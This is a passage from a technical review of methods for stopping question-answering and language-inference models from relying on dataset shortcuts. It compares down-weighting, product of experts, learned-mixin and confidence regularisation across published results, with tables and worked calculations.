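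With only ten models, the standard error of τ is about 0.25 when the true value is zero. That is precise enough to distinguish TriviaQA from Natural Questions, but not TriviaQA (0.81) from AdversarialQA (0.76) or SQuAD's validation set (0.70). There is no good evidence that any of the unseen datasets is a better measure of reliance on these shortcuts than SQuAD's validation set.

These correlations change how the gains from confidence regularisation can be interpreted. The table gives τ for each of Mikula and colleagues' three test datasets, with the change in F1 averaged over the six targeted shortcuts.

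| Test dataset | Kendall's τ | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | −0.8 | −1.9 | +1.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | −0.5 | −13.9 | +5.9 |

Natural Questions accounts for about five-sixths of confidence regularisation's total gain and for most of the learned-mixin's loss. Accuracy on Natural Questions is also the weakest indicator, among the datasets, of how much a model relies on SQuAD's shortcuts. On AdversarialQA, where accuracy is a good indicator of that reliance, none of the methods changed the average by more than 0.2 points.

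Štefánik and colleagues suspect that Natural Questions has a low correlation because of its format. Its passages contain references within the text, and SearchQA's passages, which come from the other dataset with a low correlation, contain markers between sections. A model's score may depend mainly on how well it handles these features. If so, a training method could raise or lower a model's score on Natural Questions by many points for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

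The gains could also come from shortcuts that the datasets share. Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on several datasets and tested each model on SQuAD. Every shortcut that the model learned to rely on from SQuAD also appeared after training on at least one other dataset, and training on TriviaQA strengthened the reliance on all of them. A model could therefore do well on TriviaQA by using the same shortcuts that work on SQuAD.

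However, a model trained on TriviaQA is outside its domain when it answers SQuAD questions, so it might do especially badly on the harder group for reasons other than shortcuts. Shared shortcuts also cannot fully explain the correlations. Models trained on TriviaQA are among the most reliant on SQuAD's shortcuts, which suggests the two datasets have a lot in common, yet TriviaQA has the highest τ of all the unseen datasets.

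Wu and colleagues' results also allow a rough check of their prediction that debiasing helps less where the training data's shortcuts still work. The second column of the table gives the average EM of the four bias models. The third gives that average as a percentage of the ordinary model's EM, to account for every model doing better on easier datasets. The last two columns give the average EM changes from Mb-WL and Mb-CR.

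| Test dataset | Bias models' EM | Share of ordinary EM | Change, Natural Questions training | Change, five training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | 32.1 | 50% | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| DROP | 7.9 | 41% | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| BioASQ | 13.5 | 39% | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| RACE | 7.2 | 35% | +2.5 | −0.9 |
| DuoRC | 9.5 | 27% | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| TextbookQA | 8.4 | 27% | +3.3 | +4.9 |

For models trained on Natural Questions, the gains rise almost steadily as the bias models' share falls. This is some of the better evidence that the gains are related to shortcuts. RelationExtraction, where the bias models do best, gained least. Across all six training settings and both variants, its score fell in ten of twelve comparisons.

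But six datasets are very few, and the pattern mostly disappears for models trained on all five datasets. Their accuracy fell about as much on DROP and RACE, where the bias models do badly, as on RelationExtraction. This comparison is imperfect because the bias models learned only from Natural Questions, and a model trained on five datasets may rely on other shortcuts.

### Can training cancel out the weights?

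The fading effect of weights described earlier might be a more basic cause of the weak results from weighting alone. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers with 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 epochs, the differently weighted models agreed on the label of an average test image 82% of the time, compared with 78% for models that differed only in random seed.

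The explanation comes from the shape of the ordinary loss. Let *z* measure how far an example is on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. Once *z* is large, the loss is close to e<sup>−*z*</sup>, and a weight *w* changes it to

*w*e<sup>−*z*</sup> = e<sup>−(*z* − log *w*)</sup>.

Weighting an example by *w* is equivalent to shifting its *z* by log *w*. Doubling the weight shifts *z* by only 0.69, which matters when *z* is 1 but hardly at all when *z* is 50. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing *z* and the weights matter less and less. For linear models that can separate the training data perfectly, the final boundary provably does not depend on the weights.

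This is unlikely to explain the question-answering results. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas Wu and colleagues trained for only two.

Mb-WL has a related problem that does not depend on the shape of the loss. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and both are BERT models. When they train on a single dataset, the student could reach zero loss on every example by copying the teacher exactly, whatever the weights. The weights can therefore affect the result only because training stops before that point. Mb-CR avoids this problem by changing the target probabilities, so an exact copy of the teacher would no longer have zero loss.

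Large networks can also memorise anti-shortcut examples and keep relying on the shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this with image classifiers and artificial data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In their artificial dataset, a shortcut gives the right label for 90% of the 3,000 training examples. The genuine evidence is noisier, and a simple average of it would be wrong about 16% of the time. A network that relies on the shortcut therefore has to memorise about 300 exceptions, compared with about 480 for one that relies on the genuine evidence. Training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorisation, which here is the shortcut.

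If the 300 exceptions are given more weight, the network still has to memorise only those 300 examples, and it can do so perfectly while failing on new examples of the same kind. Removing examples that the shortcut solves raises the share of exceptions in the data. If the shortcut were right only half the time, a network that relied on it would have to memorise half the data, and using the genuine evidence would be easier.

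Sagawa and colleagues found this difference on CelebA, a set of photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They increased the weight of rare combinations, such as blond men, and measured the error on the combination with the highest error rate. This error was 25.6% for their smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. When they instead removed examples until every combination was equally common, a large network's worst error was 15.1%, although only 3.4% of the training data remained.

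The same could happen in question answering. A model might memorise the answers to the training questions where the nearest date is wrong, and still choose the nearest date in a new passage. But a model that sees each question only twice has little chance to memorise it, so the results on images may not apply here.

Later work shows that weights can have a lasting effect under some conditions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) had already found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a related method, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, fails in large networks unless training also includes strong regularisation or stops early. With either change, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points on one language-inference task and two image tasks.

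Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the problem is the loss, not the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/*z*. Doubling an example's weight then has the same effect as halving *z*, however large *z* becomes, so the weight continues to matter. On two image datasets, weighting was more effective with this loss than with the ordinary one, by up to nine points of accuracy, even after the networks had fitted all the training data. Stopping early helped with both losses.

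Weights that a second model learns during training may not last as long. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) conjectures, with some experimental support, that such weights eventually become the same for every example. The learned-mixin tends to stop using its bias model, which may be a similar effect, although the method's formula does more than weight examples.

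Training for too long can also reduce accuracy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned models on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, with extra weight on the rarer class. Accuracy on the worst group collapsed as training continued, which the paper attributes to overfitting on the few examples with the most weight. Repeating those examples instead of weighting them led to a similar collapse. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) explains mathematically why weights help early in training, but only for squared loss, which extractive question-answering models do not normally use.

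Some of the differences in accuracy between methods on unseen datasets could come from how long each model was trained, rather than from how each method treats biased examples. Mikula and colleagues found that ordinary training and resampling converged within 10,000 steps, while confidence regularisation took 20,000 to 30,000 and the learned-mixin 60,000 to 100,000. With their batch size of 16, this amounts to roughly 11 to 18 passes through SQuAD for the learned-mixin, compared with fewer than two for ordinary training.

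## How does the gain depend on how biased the training data is?

Down-weighting probably helps most when a shortcut works on most training examples but fails on enough of them for a model to learn something better. If few examples are biased, there is little to correct, and if no examples contradict the shortcut, the model may have nothing else to learn from. The best evidence for this comes from datasets that researchers biased on purpose. Ordinary question-answering datasets fit the pattern only loosely.

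### Five training datasets

Wu and colleagues concluded that debiasing has more effect when the training data is more biased. The table orders their training datasets by the share of examples that all four bias models solve. The last two columns give the change in average EM on the six unseen datasets.

| Training dataset | Solved by all four (%) | Solved by at least one (%) | Training examples | Mb-WL | Mb-CR |
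|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 64.8 | 104,071 | +1.72 | +2.36 |
| HotpotQA | 6.9 | 74.5 | 72,928 | +0.57 | +0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2 | 58.1 | 61,688 | +0.75 | +0.82 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 | 61.9 | 86,588 | +0.69 | +0.76 |
| NewsQA | 1.0 | 31.8 | 74,160 | +0.49 | −0.10 |

Wu and colleagues label the NewsQA changes as EM in one table and as F1 in another. They are probably EM, because the ordinary model's score on held-out NewsQA questions in the same results is 50.3, which is closer to their five-dataset model's 46.0 EM on those questions than to its 61.4 F1.

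The correlation between the share in the first column and the gain is 0.97 for Mb-WL and 0.95 for Mb-CR, largely because of one dataset, Natural Questions. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.51 and 0.61. With only four datasets left, chance alone would produce correlations at least that far from zero about 50% and 40% of the time, respectively.

The gain on Natural Questions is also fairly close to the others, exceeding the average of the other four by 1.1 points with Mb-WL and 1.9 with Mb-CR. If each gain has a standard error of 0.7 points from the choice of test questions, these differences are about 1.4 and 2.4 standard errors, before counting variation between training runs.

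The pattern also depends on how one measures bias. If the measure is how many examples at least one bias model solves, the correlations over all five datasets are only 0.32 and 0.47. HotpotQA has the most such examples, yet it gained less than every dataset except NewsQA.

Natural Questions is also the largest of the five datasets, which could contribute to its gain. But size doesn't explain the other results, since TriviaQA is the smallest dataset and has the second-largest gain.

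A more serious problem is that the first column reflects both how biased a dataset is and how many of its examples the methods change, because Mb-WL and Mb-CR change an example only if all four bias models solve it. All four solve about 24,000 examples in Natural Questions and about 740 in NewsQA. A larger gain on Natural Questions could therefore mean that biased data benefits more from debiasing, or just that the methods changed more examples there.

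The same problem affects the NewsQA result, which Wu and colleagues take as confirmation that debiasing doesn't help when the training data has little bias. Their method leaves 99% of NewsQA unchanged, so it could hardly have helped. At least one bias model solves 32% of the dataset, and a method that acted on those examples might have done better or worse.

Training on all five datasets together gives a sixth data point, though it isn't independent of the other five. All four bias models solve about 9% of the combined examples, and the gains of 1.28 and 1.14 points are between those for Natural Questions and those for the other datasets. But two-thirds of the affected examples come from Natural Questions, so this result adds little evidence.

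### Changing the share of shortcut questions

A cleaner approach is to vary the bias within one dataset and keep everything else the same. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* does this with two datasets made from SQuAD. Each question has an easy version that a shortcut can solve and a hard version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. The paraphrases come from machine translation from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English.

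In one dataset the shortcut is type matching. For a "who" question, only the hard version keeps the sentences that name other people. In the other dataset the shortcut is word matching. Both versions include a paraphrase of the sentence containing the answer, but only the easy version also keeps the original sentence.

The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures containing 0% to 90% easy questions. Both models did worse on hard questions as the share of easy ones rose, including the 14-point fall for BiDAF described earlier. Accuracy on easy questions barely changed. A model can therefore learn to answer easy questions from hard ones, but it learns much less about answering hard questions from easy ones.

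This 14-point loss is roughly the most that debiasing could recover, and the actual gain would probably be smaller. The type-matching dataset has 6,306 training questions, so when 90% are easy, only about 630 hard ones remain to learn from. The researchers did not test any debiasing method.

Both models learned easy questions faster than hard ones. On the type-matching dataset, BERT took 250 steps to reach 90 F1 on its training questions when they were easy and 350 when they were hard. When BiDAF trained on a mixture with 10% easy questions, the gap between its scores on easy and hard test questions peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. With 90% easy questions, it soon scored about 85 F1 on the easy ones but made little progress on the hard ones over the next 800 steps.

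The researchers suggest that once the shortcut solves most of the training data, the remaining errors are too few to push the model towards a better solution. Down-weighting should help because it makes those errors a larger part of the loss. But the pattern was not uniform across the two models and two datasets. The gap narrowed later in training in three of four cases when 10% of the training questions were easy, and in one of four when 90% were. Some of the gap would remain without any shortcut, since the easy passages have fewer wrong answers to choose from or state the right one twice.

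Shortcuts differ in how many counterexamples a model needs. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD examples and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples from 0% to 100%. For the first-sentence shortcut, the model did equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples when 70% of the training examples were anti-shortcut. That is close to the natural mix in SQuAD, where 68% of answers are outside the first sentence. This result also fits the earlier finding that BERT trained on all of SQuAD shows no preference for first-sentence answers.

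Beyond 70%, scores on the shortcut examples fell. Methods that remove biased examples risk the same drop, because a model that rarely sees an answer in the first sentence may learn not to look there.

For word matching and type matching, the model did better on shortcut examples at almost every mixture. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mixture is not enough to stop a model from learning these two shortcuts, and that the training method may have to change as well. However, the shortcut examples could simply be easier, in which case equal scores on shortcut and other examples might be the wrong target. For instance, a passage with only one date leaves less room for error on a "when" question, however the model finds its answer.

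### Answers in only one sentence

Ko and colleagues tested the most extreme form of the first-sentence bias, using the training set described earlier, in which every answer is in the first sentence. Their bias model was very simple and reflected only how often answers occur in each sentence of the passage. Using it with the learned-mixin raised BERT's F1 from 37.5 to 81.6. On answers outside the first sentence, F1 rose from 12.1 to 79.8, while on first-sentence answers it stayed at about 85.

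They repeated the experiment with answers from other sentences. The table gives BERT's F1 on the whole SQuAD development set.

| Where the training answers are | Training examples | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 28,263 | 37.5 | 81.6 | +44.2 |
| Second sentence | 20,593 | 43.1 | 80.4 | +37.2 |
| Third sentence | 15,567 | 52.9 | 77.9 | +25.0 |
| Fourth sentence | 10,379 | 58.0 | 73.7 | +15.7 |
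| Fifth sentence or later | 12,610 | 66.7 | 72.3 | +5.6 |
| Anywhere (all of SQuAD) | 87,599 | 88.6 | 88.4 | −0.2 |

In each of the first four rows, every answer is in the same sentence of its passage, yet the gain shrinks steadily from row to row. This is probably because the fourth sentence starts at a different word in each passage, so position is a weaker clue to where the answer is. The gain varies with how much the shortcut damaged the ordinary model, not with the share of examples the shortcut covers. Testing a model on anti-shortcut examples might therefore be a better way to decide whether to debias it than counting the biased examples in its training data.

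The learned-mixin can recover a lot of accuracy even when the training data contains no counterexamples, because this shortcut finds the sentence containing the answer but not the answer itself. The model still has to use the question to pick the answer out of that sentence, and what it learns from this also works in other sentences.

However, the bias model has to be strong enough. Product of experts used the same bias model and reached only 42.2 F1. As Ko and colleagues write the formula, their bias model adds 1 to the log-probability of every word in the first sentence, which multiplies each word's odds by e, or about 2.7. That is far too little when the answer is always in the first sentence, so the main model still learns to prefer that sentence. The learned-mixin multiplies the 1 by *g*, which averaged 7.42. This raises the factor to about e<sup>7.42</sup>, or 1,700, so the main model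 gains little from learning the preference itself.

These tests used SQuAD's own development set, so they measure recovery from an artificial skew, not accuracy on an unseen dataset. The same is true of another experiment on Natural Questions and NewsQA, which compared equal-sized training sets whose answers were either all in the first sentence or all in later sentences. The table gives F1 on held-out questions of both kinds.

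| Training data | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, first sentence only | 56.8 | 72.8 |
| Natural Questions, later sentences only | 49.6 | 60.6 |
| NewsQA, first sentence only | 28.0 | 44.5 |
| NewsQA, later sentences only | 56.2 | 58.2 |

On Natural Questions, training without any examples whose answer is in the first sentence did more harm than training on only those examples. Removing all biased examples can therefore create a new bias as damaging as the original.

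### Too few counterexamples

A shortcut that gives the exact answer leaves much less training signal for debiasing to use. He et al. tested this on SNLI by adding a label to the start of each hypothesis. At a "cheating rate" of 90%, for example, the added label was correct for 90% of the training examples and random for the rest. In the test set it was always random. Their bias model read the whole hypothesis, to imitate a researcher who knows roughly where a bias is but not what it is.

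Ordinary models lost little accuracy until the cheating rate passed 60%, but at 90% they had lost about 20 points. Models trained with product of experts lost no more than about 5 points at any rate up to 90%. At 100%, both kinds of model did no better than guessing. At that rate, the bias model solves every training example perfectly, so the main model receives no gradient.

The number of counterexamples probably matters as well as their share. At a cheating rate of 90% on SNLI, the other 10% of examples got a random label, which is right a third of the time, so the added label was wrong for about 6.7% of the data, or roughly 37,000 examples. Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test on 20,000 examples from MNLI, but gave the remaining examples a wrong label instead of a random one, so a 90% rate would leave only 2,000 counterexamples. Product of experts again held up better than ordinary training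 when the added label was right at least 60% of the time. It still lost accuracy as that rate approached 100%, which Sanh and colleagues attribute to having very few counterexamples left.

Image classifiers behave similarly. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2021), several earlier debiasing methods did little better than ordinary training when every training image had the bias. As images without the bias became scarcer, one of the methods gave them a smaller share of the total weight and became less accurate.

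Confidence regularisation can be left with too little signal even without an artificial shortcut, as happened with the Quora question pairs. Utama and colleagues' bias model, which used only word overlap, was confidently right on more than half of the training pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI examples. Such examples get high bias weights, which severely flatten the student's targets. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the bias weight is 0.9, the student's target is only 0.57, close to chance for two labels.

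They tested the models on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words but are mostly not paraphrases. The table gives accuracy on each kind of pair.

| Training method | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 |

All three methods made large gains on non-paraphrases but lost accuracy on paraphrases. Averaged across the two columns, ordinary training scores 53%, confidence regularisation 55% and the other two methods about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the improvement on non-paraphrases therefore comes from answering "not a paraphrase" more often rather than from telling the two kinds of pair apart.

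Utama and colleagues then added up to 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data and tested on the rest of PAWS. Confidence regularisation was most effective with all 2,500, reaching 77.1% accuracy overall, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training on the same data. Adding a small number of counterexamples seems to have made debiasing more useful, as one would expect if the original dataset had too few. Because the models had trained on part of PAWS, this result does not show that the benefit would extend to other data.

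### Too little bias

When the training data has little bias, down-weighting can do more harm than good. The clearest results are from image classification. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the magnitude of a bias from its prevalence. Magnitude is how far a feature, such as a colour, shifts the probabilities of the labels. Prevalence is the share of examples with any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

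They tested a method called Learning from Failure on images of digits whose colours hint at the right answer. The method trains a bias model alongside the main model and gives each example the weight

weight = bias model's loss / (bias model's loss + main model's loss).

An example that is easy for the bias model therefore counts for less. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set. For the last column, the researchers scrambled the bias model's input images to keep the colours but remove the shapes of the digits.

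| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |

The unmodified method gained 11 points on the most biased training set but lost more than 20 on each of the less biased ones. Kuang and colleagues found that it gave too little weight to images with no biased colour. When most images lack a biased colour, the bias model learns to recognise the digits, and the method then down-weights good examples. Scrambling the images removed nearly all the harm, so the main fault was in the bias model rather than in down-weighting itself.

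Question answering has a similar risk when a bias model receives the full input, as Wu and colleagues' shallow model does. Their no-question model should be safer, since its input omits the question.

Studies differ in what they count as low bias. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) describes a dataset as having low bias when the shortcut works on 80% of examples and fails on the other 20%. Even at that level, recent methods did not consistently beat ordinary training. Natural Questions is the most biased dataset in Wu and colleagues' comparison, at 23%, but that figure counts only examples that four separate shortcuts can all solve, so it is not comparable to the 80%.

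### Is there a peak in between?

When a shortcut gives the exact answer, the gain almost certainly peaks before the training data is completely biased. In He and colleagues' experiment, debiased models were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones with no added label, far more accurate at a cheating rate of 90%, and no better at 100%. The gain therefore peaked at a very high level of bias, but it might peak earlier in a smaller dataset with fewer counterexamples.

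Kuang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Learning from Failure first rose and then fell as they strengthened the link between colour and digit. But its gain over ordinary training can keep growing after its accuracy starts to fall, because ordinary training also gets worse as bias increases.

The gain may have no such peak when a shortcut only narrows down the answer. Ko and colleagues got their largest gain when the shortcut held for every training example. Many question-answering shortcuts only narrow down the answer, since finding the right sentence or the right type of answer often leaves several candidates.

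Wu and colleagues' results cannot settle the matter for ordinary datasets, because their method itself becomes weaker when a shortcut is very common. Suppose there is one bias model, which solves a share *s* of the training examples, and the teacher solves a share *t*. The dataset factor limits the weight that each biased example can lose to 1 − *s*/*t*, so the largest possible loss across the whole dataset is

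*s*(1 − *s*/*t*).

The method can remove the most weight when *s* is half of *t*. If the teacher solves 80% of the examples, the method can remove at most 20% of the total weight when the shortcut solves 40% of the examples, but at most 10% when the shortcut solves about 68%. A smaller gain on a heavily biased dataset could therefore be due to this limit, even if stronger down-weighting would have helped.

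## Why do in-domain scores fall under some methods and rise under others?

In-domain scores fall when a method removes a shortcut that still works on the in-domain test set, leaves the model too little to learn from, or teaches it to avoid the answers the shortcut would give. Scores hold steady or rise when the method changes only a few examples, or trains on all of them using a teacher model's probabilities. The gains are mostly about one point, and distillation accounts for roughly half of the best-documented gain.

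### The mix of test questions

Suppose an ordinary model gets 90% of shortcut examples right and 60% of the rest, while a debiased model gets 86% and 64%. If a share *s* of the test set consists of shortcut examples, the ordinary model leads by

4*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 8*s* − 4 points.

The ordinary model therefore scores higher than the debiased model only when more than half of the test questions are shortcut examples. In SQuAD, 62% of the training examples can be solved by at least one of Wu and colleagues' four bias models. If the test questions had the same share of shortcut examples, the ordinary model would score 78.6 and the debiased model 77.6. With NewsQA's share of 32%, the scores would be 69.6 and 71.0.

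A method that loses *L* points on shortcut examples and gains *G* on the rest raises the overall score only if the share of shortcut examples, *s*, is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If it loses nothing on shortcut examples, any gain on the rest raises the score. A debiased model can therefore do better on the original dataset even though the shortcuts still work there.

In a natural language inference experiment, Utama and colleagues debiased BERT using a bias model that reads only the hypothesis. They then tested the debiased BERT on MNLI and on MNLI's "hard" subset, where a hypothesis-only model fails.

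| Training method | Whole test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.1 | 78.3 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 79.5 | 79.2 |

All three methods gained on the hard subset and lost overall, so they must have lost more on the remaining examples than they did overall. The learned-mixin lost nearly three times as much overall as product of experts but gained slightly less on the hard subset, so its extra loss did not come with more robustness to this shortcut.

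### A shortcut that still works

Clark and colleagues' synthetic data shows how much a shortcut can help in-domain accuracy. Besides the test set with random tokens, they used an in-domain test set where the added token was as informative as in training. The table gives accuracy on the in-domain set.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
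| Simple weighting | 82.7 | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 | 80.4 | 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 81.4 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.7 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| No shortcut in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

On the Indicator data, a model that didn't use the token would score about 78.9, so the token adds about 7.5 points to the ordinary model's score. The penalised learned-mixin scored 8.8 points below the ordinary model. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower when the token was random, so it had almost stopped using the token. Most of its loss therefore came from no longer using the token, and the other 1.3 points came from the method itself.

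A small in-domain loss can mean that the debiasing was incomplete. Product of experts lost only 5.2 points in-domain, but its accuracy was about 5 points lower with random tokens, so it was still using the shortcut.

On SQuAD, the same researchers' ordinary model scored 80.6 F1 on the development set. Simple weighting and the unpenalised learned-mixin stayed within 0.3 points of that, but both methods had barely changed the model's training. Product of experts lost 2.0 points with the filtered bias model and 2.4 with the plain one. The penalised learned-mixin, which gained the most on Adversarial SQuAD, fell to 75.9 with the filtered bias model and 74.1 with the plain one.

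The plain bias model lowered in-domain accuracy more and improved accuracy on the adversarial questions less. This may be because it also discourages the question-answering model from matching numbers and pronouns, a strategy that helps on ordinary questions and does no harm on adversarial ones.

When Utama and colleagues used product of experts to target word overlap, MNLI test accuracy fell by 1.6 points, mostly because of examples that the bias model could solve. Recombining the trained main model with the bias model restored the original accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS. The main model therefore lacked something that the bias model had supplied throughout training, but had not become worse at language inference in general.

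This result does not show whether the main model could have solved those examples another way, because product of experts gives it very little training signal from them.

### Less data to learn from

A common way to estimate how much data remains after weighting is the effective sample size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision. Suppose 62% of the examples are biased and have a weight of 0.2, and the rest have a weight of 1. Per original example, the weights add up to 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 = 0.504, and the squared weights add up to 0.62 × 0.04 + 0.38 = 0.405. The effective sample size is 0.504² / 0.405, or about 63% of the original. SQuAD's 86,588 training examples would count as about 54,000, whereas deleting the biased examples would leave 38% of them.

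Ko and colleagues trained three models on a random 32% of SQuAD to measure the effect of having less data. EM fell by 7.8 points for BiDAF and 4.8 for BERT, but only 0.6 for XLNet, which is a pre-trained language model like BERT. If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, training on 63% of SQuAD would lower EM by about 3 points for BiDAF, about 2 for BERT and about 0.3 for XLNet. Losing data could therefore explain a fall of a few points in BiDAF or BERT, but not in XLNet.

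These estimates are rough. The formula treats all examples as equally informative, but a model may learn less from biased examples than from others, since it can learn to answer easy questions by training on hard ones. The formula also measures only how uneven the weights are. If every example had a weight of 0.2, the effective sample size would still be 100% of the training set. Finally, a random sample keeps the original mix of questions, while down-weighting changes it.

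Some of the down-weighted examples may be useful. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested whether an ordinary BERT uses the same evidence as a bias model on examples that both get right. They removed one word at a time from the input and recorded how far the correct label's score fell. They then compared the two models' patterns of word importance, using 1,000 human-judged examples to set the cutoff for counting two patterns as different.

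On MNLI, BERT relied on clearly different words from the bias model in 32% of these examples, whether the bias model was a very small BERT or one that read only the hypothesis. On a fact-verification dataset, the share was about a third when the bias model read only part of the input and close to half when it was the very small BERT. In one MNLI example, the bias model predicted a contradiction mostly from the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

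Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data. But they acknowledge that BERT may have been using a different shortcut on these examples, and they did not train a model to test whether restoring the examples' weight would help.

### Avoiding the shortcut's answer

Product of experts overcorrected on the Dependent data, and overcorrection also seems to occur on real data. Utama and colleagues trained models on the Quora question pairs with debiasing against word overlap, a shortcut that favours the answer "paraphrase". The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

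| Training method | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.5 | 91.9 |

Nearly all of the accuracy loss is on the label that the shortcut favours. Product of experts lost 7.6 points on paraphrases and gained 1.0 on the other pairs, so the model was answering "not a paraphrase" more often. A general shortage of training signal would more likely have lowered accuracy on both. Confidence regularisation did lower both, which fits the explanation that flattening left most of its targets close to uniform.

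### Which examples lose influence

On Natural Questions, the change in in-domain accuracy depended heavily on the method. Wu and colleagues' ordinary model scored 63.66 EM on held-out questions. Confidence regularisation with only the similar-sentence bias model lowered this score by 5.34 points. Debiased focal loss with all four bias models raised it by 0.66 points, and multi-bias weighting raised it by 1.24 points with Mb-WL and 1.29 with Mb-CR.

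With 12,836 test questions, the choice of questions gives each difference a standard error of at most about 0.6 points. The fall is far too large to be due to chance. The two larger gains are about two standard errors, and the gain from focal loss is only about one.

Distillation accounts for about half of the in-domain gain from Mb-WL. Removing it lowered EM by 0.60 points, leaving a gain of about 0.64 over ordinary training, almost the same as the gain from focal loss. This remaining gain seems to come from the weights, although it is too small for us to be certain. The out-of-domain EM gain disappeared without distillation.

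Wu and colleagues also ran both variants with one bias model at a time. They report the results relative to the full multi-bias method, so the table also shows the changes relative to ordinary training.

| Bias model used alone | Examples solved (%) | Mb-WL vs multi-bias | Mb-WL vs ordinary | Mb-CR vs multi-bias | Mb-CR vs ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question word | 47.5 | −0.75 | +0.49 | −3.88 | −2.59 |
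| Similar sentence | 51.0 | −0.66 | +0.58 | −6.63 | −5.34 |
| No question | 38.5 | −0.13 | +1.11 | −2.24 | −0.95 |
| Shallow | 38.7 | +0.46 | +1.70 | −4.11 | −2.82 |

With a single bias model, Mb-WL still beat ordinary training in every case. Mb-CR always did worse, probably because strong flattening can remove most of the correct word's probability in a long passage, as in the earlier 150-word example.

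The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the single-bias versions of Mb-CR appear to omit the dataset factor, which would make their flattening much stronger. Wu and colleagues do not say whether the single-bias versions of Mb-WL omit it too.

When Wu and colleagues removed the dataset factor but kept all four bias models, Mb-CR still beat ordinary training by 0.72 points and Mb-WL still beat it by 0.92, so the factor is not the main protection for in-domain accuracy. Without the factor, flattening the 23% of examples that all four bias models solve gave a small gain, while flattening the 51% that the similar-sentence model solves caused the 5.34-point fall. Taking the minimum across bias models therefore seems to matter most for confidence regularisation.

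It also keeps nearly all the data in use. If 23.2% of the examples have a weight of 0.74, as in the earlier worked example, the effective sample size is about 99% of the original.

### Gains from the teacher

The in-domain gains vary across training datasets. The table gives the ordinary model's EM and the changes in EM and F1.

| Training data | Ordinary EM | EM, Mb-WL | EM, Mb-CR | F1, Mb-WL | F1, Mb-CR |
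|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.7 | +1.24 | +1.29 | +1.08 | +1.21 |
| TriviaQA | 58.2 | +1.63 | +0.85 | +1.78 | +1.42 |
| HotpotQA | 55.5 | +1.00 | +0.99 | +0.28 | +0.23 |
| SQuAD | 79.2 | +0.58 | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.21 |
| NewsQA | 50.3 | −0.26 | +0.14 | – | – |
| All five | 62.2 | +1.18 | +1.31 | +1.22 | +1.34 |

On SQuAD and HotpotQA, most of the gain in EM does not appear in F1, so the students trained on these datasets probably got better at choosing exactly where answers start and end, not at finding them. On NewsQA, where both methods amount to plain distillation, accuracy hardly changed, so distillation alone does not always raise in-domain accuracy.

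The teachers seem to matter more with all five datasets. Each dataset has a teacher trained only on it, and one student learns from all five. The table compares the scores of the five-dataset models with the score of an ordinary single-dataset model, which should be close to the teacher's.

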